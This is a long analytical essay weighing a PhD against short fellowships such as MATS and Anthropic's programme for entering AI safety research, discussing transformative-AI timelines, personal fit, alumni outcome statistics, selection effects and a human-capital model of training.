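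These examples show that newcomers can produce important results within a year, but not how often that happens. Anthropic picked them for a page that invites applications. It reports that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, but publishing something is much easier than producing an important result. Some fellows are also new to AI safety but already have strong backgrounds in physics, mathematics or computer security.

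The fellows also chose from ideas their mentors had pitched. The results are therefore good evidence that newcomers can carry out an expert's idea, but only weak evidence that they can learn to come up with their own in four months. Gleave would probably agree, since he recommends the PhD mainly to future research leads.

Supporters of the fast route can reply that the field needs many people to carry out ideas. MATS distinguishes Connectors, who define new research agendas, from Iterators, who develop existing ones through experiments, and Amplifiers, who help research teams grow. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Iterators have historically been in the highest demand. If that continued, most newcomers could be useful without ever setting an agenda. But demand has started to shift as organisations grow and AI coding tools make engineering easier, which weakens the reply.

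### The commitment a PhD requires

A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that this is too long to commit just to gain skills or credibility. Much of what a doctoral student learns may also be about the wrong problems. It argues that most academic papers on AI safety have no effect on the world, because they address problems that don't matter in practice or never reach anyone who could use them. People inside AI companies hear about safety problems as they arise and can put a solution straight into a product. Academics often have to guess what the problems are, and may spend years working on the wrong ones.

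This argument for the fast route is strongest for applied research that companies could use soon. The author accepts that fundamental research takes longer to have an effect and that companies shouldn't be expected to adopt it immediately. The essay also draws largely on one person's experience, and its author calls the claims "somewhat hot takes". Even for applied research, a fellowship helps only if the mentor is closer to the practical problems than an academic supervisor would be, which is likely at Anthropic or OpenAI.

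A fellowship also lets people find out whether research suits them, and those who dislike it can leave after 12 weeks. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* recommends trying a fellowship, an internship or a job before starting a doctorate, because the experience can still change the decision then.

Students can leave a PhD too. The author did, having planned from the outset to reconsider after a while. The three-to-seven-year commitment is therefore less binding than it sounds, although the author says that many students who should quit do not, partly because it feels like failing or letting people down. A commenter on the essay, who was promoting a doctoral programme at Lancaster University, replied that a PhD is the easiest research funding to get for people who don't already have one, and that students can attend fellowships during the degree. This is a good answer for students with a supportive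 supervisor and a free choice of topic, but it does little for those whose supervisor hired them for a fixed project.

### Starting while the field is small

One more researcher makes more difference to a field of a hundred people than to a field of ten thousand. Early researchers also get to make the easier discoveries, which later researchers can build on. Some early researchers start organisations that employ others, as MATS alumni did with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. People who spend the field's early years in training therefore miss years of research when their work would have contributed more than it will later.

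This argument is stronger when the field is small. When MATS began in late 2021, a newcomer could be among the first to work on a topic. MATS now has 631 alumni, and more than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows. People who start in 2027 will often join a research agenda that dozens of others already work on. The argument is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than it was five years ago, though it still has some force in neglected areas.

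Kidd gives a reason that applies whatever the size of the field. In his interview, recorded shortly before MATS's January 2026 deadline, he took 2033 as a reasonable median for AGI but gave extra weight to earlier dates, because an early arrival would leave less time for technical research and policy and could therefore be more dangerous. Labenz preferred to prepare for short timelines and end up with time to spare. That is sensible if people give up little to prepare, but someone who gives up good training to be ready by 2028 will have lost a lot if AGI arrives in 2040.

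Career advice has moved in the same direction. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), published in April, 80,000 Hours asked readers to consider whether their plans matched their own timelines and whether they should aim for results sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists an article by Luisa Rodriguez, published on 30 November 2026 under the line "Spend 2027 working on AI safety".

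People who expect transformative AI soon can easily underrate what they could still do, especially if they think contributing means writing a thesis or founding a research agenda. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, a fellow who finishes in April 2027 and goes straight into a research job has 32 months, enough for eight projects as long as an Anthropic fellowship. Most of these projects would probably achieve little, but one result as useful as the jailbreak defence would justify the effort. If transformative AI arrives in late 2027, the same fellow has time for only one or two projects, so this argument is much stronger if transformative AI is three years away than if it is months away.

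### The pressure for quick results

Critics worry that short projects push people towards questions that will yield a publishable result in time. The incentives at MATS make this plausible. A fellow who wants the extension has to impress a mentor and anonymous reviewers with 12 weeks of work. Three failed approaches to a hard question may teach the fellow more than an easy success, but they will probably impress the mentor and reviewers less.

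Two features of the programme reduce the problem. Most fellows go on to the extension, where they have up to a year and can change direction. Results other than conference papers also count. MATS's review of a 2024 cohort's extension found that 75% of the scholars had published something, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

Universities have a similar problem. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that academics often judge a project first by whether it would make a publishable and popular paper, because grants and jobs depend on publications. Gleave also finds that many doctoral students waste their freedom on incremental work. But a student with a patient supervisor can choose to spend two years on something difficult, which a fellow in the main programme cannot do. Fellowships are therefore a reasonable way into experiments that produce results within weeks, but a poor way into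 theoretical work that may produce none for a year.

### Crowding into popular agendas

Fellowships might also concentrate newcomers in topics that are already popular. Fellows mostly work on what their mentors offer, and mentors mostly offer what they already study. A topic with no senior researchers gets no fellows, while one with many can take many fellows, some of whom will become mentors on the same topic.

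In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg set out to map where this process is sending people. Garg, who had been applying for research positions in AI safety, collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a bet by senior researchers, so the combined list shows the topics in which the field is training its next researchers.

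Counting projects is an imperfect test of crowding. One stream may take several fellows while another takes none, so the share of projects on a topic can differ a good deal from the share of people. Themes also overlap. For example, a project on SPAR's spring 2026 list that aims to detect deception from a model's internal signals falls under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. A popular topic may also deserve the attention it gets, and project counts can't show whether it does.

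Kidd responds that MATS is diversified, like an index fund, because it accepts many different theories of how to make AI safe and supports a few long shots. But an index fund holds most of whatever is already largest, so the comparison partly supports the objection. Kidd says that most of the field's money and people are behind one broad strategy, building AI systems that speed up safety research more than they speed up the development of more powerful AI. A fellowship that mirrors the field will train most of its fellows for that strategy. If the strategy is wrong, the fast route will have quickly produced many researchers with the same blind spot.

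*AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, despite broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety. MATS's track for founders and field-builders partly addresses this. But newcomers suited to operations or communications will still find few fellowships to apply for, and would gain even less from a PhD.

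## The case for deciding on personal fit and keeping both routes open

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023), Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued that people should concentrate on how well a particular PhD would suit them and give much less weight to forecasts. He thinks fit changes the value of a PhD far more than differences between timelines do. Supporters of both routes tie their advice more closely to a forecast. Gleave finds a PhD unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away, and defenders of fellowships stress how little time may be left.

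Fit depends on the position as well as the person. Supervisors differ in how much direction and support they give, and research groups differ in size and in how closely people work together. Some degrees include a lot of classes. Students differ in what they want from all of these, and in whether the jobs they hope to get require a doctorate. Lawsen suspects that fit matters much more for a PhD than for the average career choice, because a PhD can be so hard emotionally and intellectually. He thinks many people shouldn't do one, however far away transformative AI is.

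### Planning around a median

When Lawsen wrote, the median on a Metaculus question about AGI was July 2027, before a six-year PhD started in 2023 would finish. But the forecasters gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027 itself, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years away. Lawsen sets aside the 9% chance they gave that it had already arrived, which raises the chance of arrival after January 2029 to 41 out of 91, or 45%. He reasons that if work done after AGI is worthless, delaying a career by six years leaves it with 45% of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a bit more than twice as useful.

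This calculation treats a career as a single contribution that either comes in time or doesn't. If AGI arrives in 2031, someone who started work in 2023 will have worked for eight years and someone who waited until 2029 for two, but the calculation counts them equally. It therefore makes waiting look better than it is.

The calculation also ignores the research the student does during the PhD. Lawsen thinks a PhD is usually more like an entry-level research job than more school, although the first year or two of an American PhD often involves classes. He mentions Collin Burns, who was only in the second year of his doctorate when he published a paper Lawsen admired. People who skip the PhD also spend their first couple of years learning the basics. And if a career requires a doctorate, skipping it leads to a different career, which could be much better or much worse for reasons unrelated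 to AI.

The same rough calculation gives very different answers with the forecasts of 2026. Under Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, a five-year delay has to make someone 1.25 times as useful to break even. Under the Metaculus median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, it has to make them more than twice as useful. The difference between a generous supervisor and an absent one could plausibly be larger than that gap, so Lawsen's claim is reasonable for someone choosing between those two forecasts, though he doesn't measure how much fit matters. The claim fails if Lifland and colleagues are right, because even a perfect supervisor could do little for a student in one term.

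### Where dates still matter

Lawsen grants several exceptions. He thinks nobody can forecast AGI reliably, so people should spread their probabilities more widely than Metaculus does. A wider spread makes late dates more likely, but it may also make very early ones more likely, which counts against waiting. He also accepts that a PhD purely to build skills looks worse on very short timelines, and that a student can't be sure of finding a supervisor who will allow work on alignment. He thinks people who might be able to go straight into the job they want should find out before starting a doctorate.

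Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Lawsen that fit matters a lot but that the post understated the reasons for urgency. He agreed that moving a median from 25 years to 20 should hardly affect the decision, but said that someone's probability of AI arriving within ten years could greatly affect how much time they should spend building skills. Ord's fairly cautious median is now only about twelve years away. Most of the disagreement in 2026 is therefore within the range where Todd expects dates to matter, which makes Lawsen's advice less safe now than it was in 2023.

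Career stage matters too. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd explained that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can do a lot within two years, while a new graduate has little influence yet and may do more good by preparing for a somewhat later date. Two people with the same forecast can therefore reasonably choose different routes.

### Applying while undecided

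Someone can put off the choice by preparing for both routes. When Bilal Chughtai applied for PhDs, he had done an AI safety research programme and about a year of technical safety work, and he was unsure whether he wanted a PhD. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, he recommends that others in this position apply too, especially if they have just finished a programme like MATS and have no firm plans.

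His main reason is the academic calendar. Many applications are due by mid-December for a start the following autumn, so someone who misses one round has to wait another year. An applicant who gets an offer has until the autumn to see how their views and the world change. Before the current urgency about AI, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017) made much the same argument for planning ahead.

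Applying takes fairly little time and money. Chughtai estimates a few days of full-time work at minimum and a few weeks for someone who applies carefully to many places, plus fees of around $80 per application. One reader asked two chatbots how long a single application would take and got estimates of 37 to 59 hours. Another, who had once applied in two weeks and received an offer, thought these were far too high. Most of the effort goes into the first application, since later ones can reuse the statement and the references, but one reader with experience in chemistry thought that tailoring each application had been worthwhile.

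References are harder to arrange. Good programmes want letters from established researchers who have supervised the applicant, and someone who has never done research can't get these in a fortnight. A fellowship mentor can write one, which makes the fellowship useful preparation for a PhD. Even with good references, an applicant may get no offer. Another reader put the acceptance rate at about 10% for Britain's government-funded doctoral training centres in AI.

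Chughtai got a few good offers and became more enthusiastic about a PhD over the following year, though he still might not have accepted one. Writing the applications also made him work out what interested him and led to useful conversations with professors. He takes no strong position on whether people with a competitive alternative should choose the PhD. For someone who expects to spend the next year looking for a job, applying for a funded alternative is a good use of a few weeks.

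### Ways to combine the routes

A fellow in MATS's winter 2027 cohort who applies for PhDs in December 2026 will finish the main programme in April, about five months before a September start. By then the fellow will know much more about whether research suits them, and may also have a place in the MATS extension or a job offer. This plan works only if the university will wait for a decision. Chughtai advises applicants who get an offer to tell the adviser openly that they might not come. He expects them to decide before the start date, and a student who wants to defer for a year would have to ask the department.

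Others work before applying to a PhD. *Reflections of a Pinoy applying to CS PhD programs abroad* (2025) is a Filipino researcher's account of deciding in 2021 to do a PhD but applying only four years later, after jobs in several countries. One commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* recommends taking an ordinary job first, because it helps people tell a real interest in research from a reluctance to leave university.

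Students can also use the fast route during a PhD. Chughtai points out that if their department turns out badly, they can often visit another academic lab or work from an AI safety hub in Berkeley, Boston or London. He says Berkeley has historically had the most people who think about existential risks from AI, with close links to the wider Bay Area community. Gleave also recommends working from a hub, but the student's supervisor has to allow the absences.

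### Leaving after two years

Nanda told Wiblin that the belief that people need to finish a PhD is "completely false". He sees the degree as an environment for learning, which a student should leave when something better comes along, and says it is often quite easy to take a year's leave of absence first. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels to leave a PhD in interpretability a few years early and join his team at Google DeepMind. Nanda admits he is biased about this case. Engels had already done excellent work, so his example is weak evidence about students who leave because their research is going badly.

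A student who leaves a PhD after two years keeps any papers and code, their technical skills and their contacts, which employers in AI safety care about more than the degree. They may not have developed much judgement, though. Two years into an American PhD, they may have spent half the time on classes, and on Gleave's plan they would only just be moving from other people's ideas to their own. They would therefore miss most of the practice in setting a direction, which is Gleave's main reason for doing a PhD. Someone who already expects to leave after two years would usually do better with a fellowship and its extension, which take less time and can provide up to 15 months of supervised research. Staying takes less time for a British student, who may finish the degree within another year or two.

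Students who leave a PhD two-thirds of the way through do so without a doctorate, so they won't qualify to be professors or satisfy government agencies that want one. They may also lose their supervisor's goodwill, and with it a good reference. Students from abroad may lose their right to stay in the country if it depended on their enrollment.

Chughtai warns that leaving could upset the adviser and harm the AI safety community. He doesn't explain how it would harm the community, but a professor who has lost two safety students to companies might well refuse a third. That would hurt later applicants, who already have few academics willing to supervise AI safety work. Chughtai suspects that highly driven people are more likely to leave whatever their field, but even if he is right, the professor has still lost a student.

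Leaving is therefore possible, but it has more drawbacks than "you can just leave" implies, and the decision itself can be hard. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by a former student, says that having planned a review from the outset made the decision easier and that leaving "turned out great".

### Returning to a PhD

Lawsen thinks it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one. Someone who turns down a place in 2027 and changes their mind in 2030 has to find referees, compete for a place again and wait until autumn 2031 to start. A five-year degree would then end in 2036, four years later than if they had accepted the first offer. People who have dropped out of one PhD may also find it harder to get into another. Even a formal leave of absence often becomes permanent. The student in *I dropped out of my PhD* took leave to pursue a start-up outside AI safety and could in theory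 go back, but doesn't plan to.

Money makes returning even harder. One independent researcher told Lawsen that the pay gap with industry had been a big reason to avoid a PhD. The researcher now wanted to meet more academics, publish more and work more rigorously, but found that this took more initiative without a doctorate. Lower credibility might also hinder some plans. The researcher still thought the choice had been worthwhile, because it left them free to learn only the skills that alignment research needs.

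The asymmetry may favour starting a PhD, since a student can leave if timelines shorten. Lawsen gives a reason to act as if timelines are short instead. Someone who learns that AGI is further away than expected still has time to change plans, but it is too late to switch if their timelines shorten because AGI has arrived. He is unsure which consideration is stronger. That depends on how much warning people get. A student who sees AI research speeding up a year or two before AGI arrives can make good use of the freedom to leave, provided that an employer wants them then.

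### A funder's decision

Personal fit can settle one person's choice. A student with a patient supervisor and a good topic may do best in a PhD on most timelines, while a PhD may be wrong for someone who hates working alone, whatever the timeline. But a funder has to decide how many places to pay for on each route before knowing who will fill them, and forecasts affect that number even if every applicant chooses the right route.

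Suppose a funder has 100 good applicants. A PhD would make 60 of them at least 1.25 times as useful as a fellowship would, and 20 of those 60 more than twice as useful. On Lawsen's rough calculation, Ord's forecast would justify 60 PhD places, whereas the Metaculus forecast would justify 20 at most. The funder should rank applicants for PhD places by fit and use the forecast to decide how many places to fund.

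Tristan Cook made a similar objection in a comment on Lawsen's post. He thought the AI safety community could try to estimate how many of its members should do PhDs, and that shorter timelines had probably lowered that number. A person would then need to be a better fit than before to justify the degree. Lawsen replied that centrally deciding what share of people should take each path is usually a bad way to allocate talent, but he acknowledged that he hadn't argued for this.

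His reply is good advice for individuals, who know more about themselves than any planner does, but it doesn't help a funder with a fixed budget. Even a funder that let its grantees pick their own route would have to decide how to divide its budget between PhDs that last years and fellowships that last months.

A funder can divide its money between timelines, which a student can't do with a career. In his comment, Todd suggests as an illustration that if timelines under ten years, medium timelines and longer ones each seem one-third likely, it might be best for about 70% of people to plan for the first and 15% for each of the others. He gives short timelines extra weight because he thinks the community can have more impact if AI arrives soon. Under such a split, some people would still train for the long term, and fit is a sensible way to choose them.

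Organisations also have to make commitments that advice to individuals can avoid. When 80,000 Hours moved its focus to AI in 2025, it said it was "taking a bet" that might not work out, and that people with different timelines might disagree. If a funder bets on short timelines and stops paying for doctorates, applicants who would have suited one may not be offered a place, even if they judged their own fit correctly.

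## What each route has been shown to produce

A funder deciding how to split its money between doctorates and fellowships needs to know how many senior researchers each route produces. Gleave thinks people typically need around five years of practice to lead research, and defenders of fellowships answer with examples of newcomers who did important work within a year. Both could be right, because people may do good research before they can lead it. Most published figures measure only whether people do research, not whether they can lead it. Programmes count alumni who have jobs or papers in AI safety, which they can do a few months after a cohort ends, but it takes years to find out who can set a research direction and supervise others.

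The best-documented fellowships are MATS and Anthropic's. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, is a useful comparison because it reaches far more people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports how many BlueDot participants now work in the field.

| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, or 46% of those from the first four programmes | 78% researching alignment or control; 68% had published alignment research |
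| MATS, autumn 2026 announcement | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% working in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic, page for applications due in January 2026 | Fellows in previous cohorts | Over 80% produced papers |
| Anthropic, programme page | Fellows in past cohorts | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
| 80,000 Hours, on BlueDot Impact | More than 7,000 people | Nearly 1,000 in full-time AI safety roles |

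### How many alumni stay in AI safety

The 2024 survey is the only one of these with a known response rate, so it is the easiest to check. About 157 people had been through MATS's first four programmes, and 72 of them replied. Of those, 56 (78%) were working on alignment or control, or researching alignment independently. The share among all participants could be anywhere from 36%, if all 85 people who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. It is probably a little below 78%, since people who have left AI safety have less reason to fill in the survey.

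The 78% also includes people in very different positions, since only 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or control and the other 29% were independent researchers. Independent research can be excellent, but some people do it while they look for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

MATS's more recent figures cover many more people, but they don't all describe the same group. When MATS announced its summer 2026 programme, it wrote that about 80% of its 446 alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. A few months later it gave the same 80% only for people who had graduated before 2025. Its latest figure is 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The share may have fallen only because the 2025 graduates have had less time to find work. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the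 80% includes independent researchers with grants, as the survey figure did.

Anthropic's 35% is a narrower measure because it counts only the fellows Anthropic hired. Its researchers watch fellows work for months before the company makes an offer, so being hired is good evidence that a fellow is useful there. It is weaker evidence of leadership, since employers often find even three months too short to judge whether someone can work independently. The other 65% haven't necessarily failed, because Anthropic has also helped many fellows into safety work at other organisations.

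BlueDot's share is about one in seven, which is impressive for an introductory course. But 80,000 Hours estimates that just over a thousand people were working full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2025. If both counts used the same definition and date, nearly everyone in the field would have come through BlueDot. More likely, BlueDot defines an AI safety role more broadly, or the field has grown a lot since then. Comparing programmes by their headline percentages is therefore risky, even before asking what each one contributed.

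### What the publication figures count

When Anthropic launched the fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper on which they were first author or joint first author. Its later figure of over 80% seems close to that aim but probably covers very few people. The copy of the programme's terms published by the University of Chicago attributes the figure to "one of our earlier cohorts". Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* identifies it as the first cohort, when the programme lasted six months and had room for 10 to 15 people. If that cohort had ten fellows, the figure would represent at least nine people.

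Anthropic more recently reported that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published their work. This figure is a better guide to what a new fellow should expect. The programme hasn't necessarily got worse, since a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, later fellows had four months instead of six, and some of the newest may not have finished writing up.

The MATS survey defined publications broadly. The most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share their work, and 45% of respondents had written one. A good forum post can influence the field more than a conference paper does, but it can be published without review.

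Publication rates also depend heavily on how long after the program they are measured. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS data, groups fellows by the last cohort they joined. In one older group, 31 of 33 fellows had at least one publication, compared with 12 of 87 in the newest group, which had had only about six months to publish. The site hosting the analysis is not MATS's own, and some of the analysis appears to be automated, so these numbers should be treated with some caution.

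Even a perfect count of papers couldn't settle the dispute about leadership, because most fellows write up an idea that came from their mentor.

### Alumni who lead research

MATS says that 10% of the 527 alumni it had at the time, or about 50 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. It also credits alumni with founding more than 30 initiatives of all kinds. In his Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd named Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Paul Riechers of Simplex as alumni who have set new research agendas. He thought there were probably dozens more.

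These examples show that some people who take the fast route become research leaders, but not that the fellowship made them leaders. Kidd put Hobbhahn in a similar class to Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, who both became prominent in interpretability very young. With people like that, he said, "our main job is just to get out of their way". If he is right, MATS deserves credit for finding them and introducing them to the right people, but its training explains little of their success.

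Counting founders is also a poor way to count senior researchers. A co-founder may spend most of their time on fundraising and hiring, and the count leaves out someone who supervises six researchers at Google DeepMind but hasn't founded anything. The most useful number would be the share of alumni who now lead a research team or mentor junior researchers, but none of the published percentages measures that.

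It is also early to look for such people. MATS began in late 2021, so even its first fellows have only just had the five years that Gleave thinks a research lead needs. About three-quarters of its 631 alumni took part after the summer 2023 programme and finished less than three years ago. Some follow-ups have been much shorter. In one, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 fellows about five months after their extension ended, which was long enough to ask about jobs and papers but far too short to see who would become senior.

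Average outcomes may also be a poor measure of a programme's value. In a discussion of its summer 2023 programme, MATS acknowledged that the top few fellows might account for most of its impact. If so, a programme that produced two exceptional research leads and 58 people who left the field could be worth more than one that placed all 60 in ordinary research jobs, despite its much lower retention rate.

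### What happens to doctoral students

Figures for doctorates cover many more people over longer periods, but they rarely separate AI safety from the rest of computer science.

Many doctoral students never finish. The Council of Graduate Schools, an American association, followed students who started in the early 1990s and found that about 57% had their doctorate ten years later, with a lower share in computer science. Those figures are old, and machine learning students now have better reasons to leave early. Completion is also a poor measure of what the field gains, because it counts people like Josh Engels, who left his PhD for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, as dropouts.

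About 71% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011, according to Stanford University's AI Index. This doesn't necessarily hurt AI safety, because several of the largest safety teams are at companies, but it weakens the case for doctorates as a source of future professors. The figures don't show how many of these graduates work on safety and how many make AI more capable.

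Funders of safety-focused doctorates are in the best position to provide the missing data on outcomes, because they know whom they paid. They could publish how many students finished, where all of them work now, including those who left early, and how many people they supervise. Without these figures, the claim that a PhD reliably produces senior researchers depends mostly on the fact that many of today's leaders have doctorates.

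Judging the routes by the backgrounds of the field's leaders can easily mislead. Suppose that 1,000 people with PhDs and 100 people who took only a fellowship enter the field, and that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second become leaders. Three-quarters of the leaders have PhDs, but the fellows were more than three times as likely to become leaders. These numbers are invented, and in reality either group could have the higher rate. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many people started on each route.

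### People who take both routes

Many fellows have already had long training. In the 2024 survey, 20% of respondents had a PhD and another 40% had a master's degree. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, according to MATS, 10% had a PhD and 48% were still working towards a degree. Kidd more recently estimated that about 15% of fellows have PhDs, while 20% have no bachelor's degree yet.

Others move between the two routes. One survey respondent was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research that began at MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project. A third was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. If any of them leads a research group in 2032, the success could be credited to both routes. Kidd himself took part in MATS's pilot while doing a physics PhD, which he completed in 2023.

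A retention figure for MATS as a whole can't show what the fast route does for someone who skips a PhD, because some participants have one. MATS would have to report results separately for people who had a doctorate when they arrived, people who got one later and people who never did. The 2024 survey was too small for that, since only about 14 of its 72 respondents had PhDs. The comparison is much more realistic with 631 alumni.

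Previous experience also seems to matter. Kidd, who runs MATS, the largest fast-track programme, told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and that staying in academia for a PhD is a strong option for many people. This suggests that some of MATS's best results come from adding a few months to years of earlier training. It doesn't prove that a PhD teaches leadership, because people who are good at research are also more likely to have done some already.

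### How much selection explains

A programme that admits only very capable people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. The same is true of a good PhD programme, so selection makes both routes look better than they are, and it is hard to work out by how much.

One of the unsigned analyses of MATS data tested whether a model could predict from applications which fellows would go on to publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the model correctly picked the one who published about three times in four. The most useful predictor in recent cohorts was a score for the applicant's publication record, so the fellows who published after MATS were partly those who had been publishing before it. The samples were small, and the model was tested on the same fellows it had learned from, which makes it look more accurate than it would be for a new cohort.

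Applications were worse at predicting how mentors would rate fellows during the programme. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, applications accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. An overview from the same site, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), found that scores on a standard coding test helped applicants get in but had almost no relation to their later ratings.

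Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found something similar in medicine when they studied students in American programmes that combine a medical degree with a PhD. None of the information about applicants predicted how they did in the programme, how much research they did later or where they chose to work, even when the researchers compared the top fifth of applicants with the bottom fifth.

Selection may still matter a lot, because both sets of results cover only people who got in, all of whom had already passed a demanding test. A measure that is useless for ranking admitted fellows can still separate them well from the thousands who applied. Mentors may also value qualities that no application form captures. But the results suggest that admissions staff can't tell very precisely who will do best, so the last people admitted and the first people rejected are probably much alike. Following both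 groups would allow a fair comparison.

### What alumni would have done anyway

MATS has tried to measure its own effect by surveying alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines "probably" with the weaker "possibly". Fewer alumni reported specific benefits. Only 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, another 14% said one to six months, and 8% said the quality was much higher.

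Many fellows were already on their way into the field. When asked what they would have done in the winter of 2023–24 without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and 21% mentioned a technology company that didn't work on alignment. (People could choose more than one answer.) In a forum comment, Kidd explained that MATS emphasises speeding people up over converting them to AI safety, because producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of very few mentors. Speeding people up can be very valuable, but someone who would have reached the same job a year later shouldn't count as a whole extra researcher.

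Alumni also credit MATS with benefits other than teaching. According to an unsigned summary of a 2025 alumni survey, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average. Even so, their answers suggest that much of the benefit comes from helping fellows persuade employers to hire them. This helps the fellow more than the field, since an equally good applicant might have got the job instead.

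Most respondents reported no harm from the fellowship, but people who had a bad experience may have been less likely to answer. One respondent thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said that leaving for MATS had slightly strained relations with their PhD supervisor.

BlueDot's effect is even less certain. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of BlueDot's nearly 1,000 working alumni about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The calculation is sensible, but the 10% is an assumption, and the total would be about ten careers at 1% or about 500 at 50%. A Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in AI safety gives some independent support for a substantial effect, since over 60% named a particular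 project of this kind as one of the most important influences on their path. But the survey did not include people who tried the same projects and then left AI safety.

### Following the applicants who narrowly missed

The most practical way to separate the effects of training from those of selection is to compare fellows who narrowly got into a programme with applicants who narrowly missed. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. If the people near the cut-off are nearly equal in ability, later differences between them should mostly reflect the programme. Kidd has noted that many of the applicants MATS rejects are proficient researchers, so they would make a serious comparison group.

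The study would record every applicant near the admission cut-off before the programme starts and follow them for at least five years. Outsiders who didn't know who had been admitted would judge from public records whether each person had set a research agenda, supervised juniors or left the field. This would avoid relying on alumni to describe their own success and include people who ignore surveys. Kidd agrees that independent analysis of MATS is preferable to MATS's analysis of itself.

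One cohort wouldn't be enough to measure the effect of MATS on the near misses. Suppose that 10% of them would become senior researchers within five years without MATS, and 20% with it. A study would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS planned three programmes for 2026, so a year's waiting lists might supply nearly that many. If the true figures were 5% and 10%, each group would need about 430 people, or more than two years of waiting lists. Even a study that large could miss the benefit if most of it came from a handful of exceptional people.

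Some near misses also get a place later when others decline, and some apply again. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. The researchers should therefore compare people by the first decision they received. If a quarter of the near misses later took part, this would understate MATS's effect by roughly a quarter, but it would avoid the worse mistake of excluding the most determined people. Holding a lottery among applicants whom mentors rated about equally would make the comparison fairer still.

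This design compares MATS with whatever rejected applicants do instead, which may be a job, another fellowship or a PhD. To compare fellowships with doctorates directly, the researchers would also need to recruit people who apply for both, as Chughtai recommends, before those people receive any decisions. The most informative cases would be people whose route depended on luck, such as someone who got a doctoral place but narrowly missed MATS and someone who got a MATS place but narrowly missed a funded doctorate.

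Five years is too short for this second comparison to be fair to PhD students, because they will only just have graduated, while the fellows will have spent most of that time in research jobs. The researchers would need to check again after ten years, by which time transformative AI may well have arrived. They could get results sooner for MATS alone. Its application data goes back to a cohort that finished about two years ago, so researchers could start now to trace the people who narrowly missed that cohort and have five-year results by 2029.

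## How the choice depends on when transformative AI arrives

No published data show how much research people do after a PhD or a fellowship. Someone choosing now can still guess both amounts and calculate which route would lead to more research for each arrival date. Economists have made this kind of calculation for ordinary careers since the 1960s. People worried about AI have been adapting it since at least 2014, with the added difficulty that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

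### Training and the time left to use it

An ordinary career ends at retirement. The economist Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, modelled a worker who divides their time between earning money and acquiring skills. Training costs the worker some earnings now, plus any fees, and raises earnings in every later year until the end date. Ben-Porath worked out what one more unit of skill is worth to someone with N years left:

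value = (a ÷ k) × (1 − e^(−kN))

Here a is what the unit earns in a year, and k is the interest rate plus the rate at which skills go out of date. For example, if a is 1 and k is 5%, the unit is worth 17.3 with 40 years left, 7.9 with ten, 2.8 with three and nothing on the last day. The interest rate may not matter to someone who measures value in research rather than money. If their skills also stay current, each unit is worth the research it adds in a year times the number of years left.

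In Ben-Porath's model, people train mainly when they are young because they have the longest time to benefit. If transformative AI ended everyone's useful research at once, a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old would have the same number of years to use a doctorate. Beginners would still have more reason to train than experienced researchers, because they would give up less research while studying.

Economists have also used the model to explain why people get more education as they live longer, but the evidence for this use is weaker. Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, added leisure to the model and found that longer lives increase education through this mechanism only if total lifetime work also rises. It did not rise for American men born between 1840 and 1970. A skill is still worth less to someone who will use it less, but the result is a reason to count working time rather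 than calendar years. A graduate who spends the first year after a PhD looking for a job and applying for grants has lost a year in which the training was supposed to pay off.

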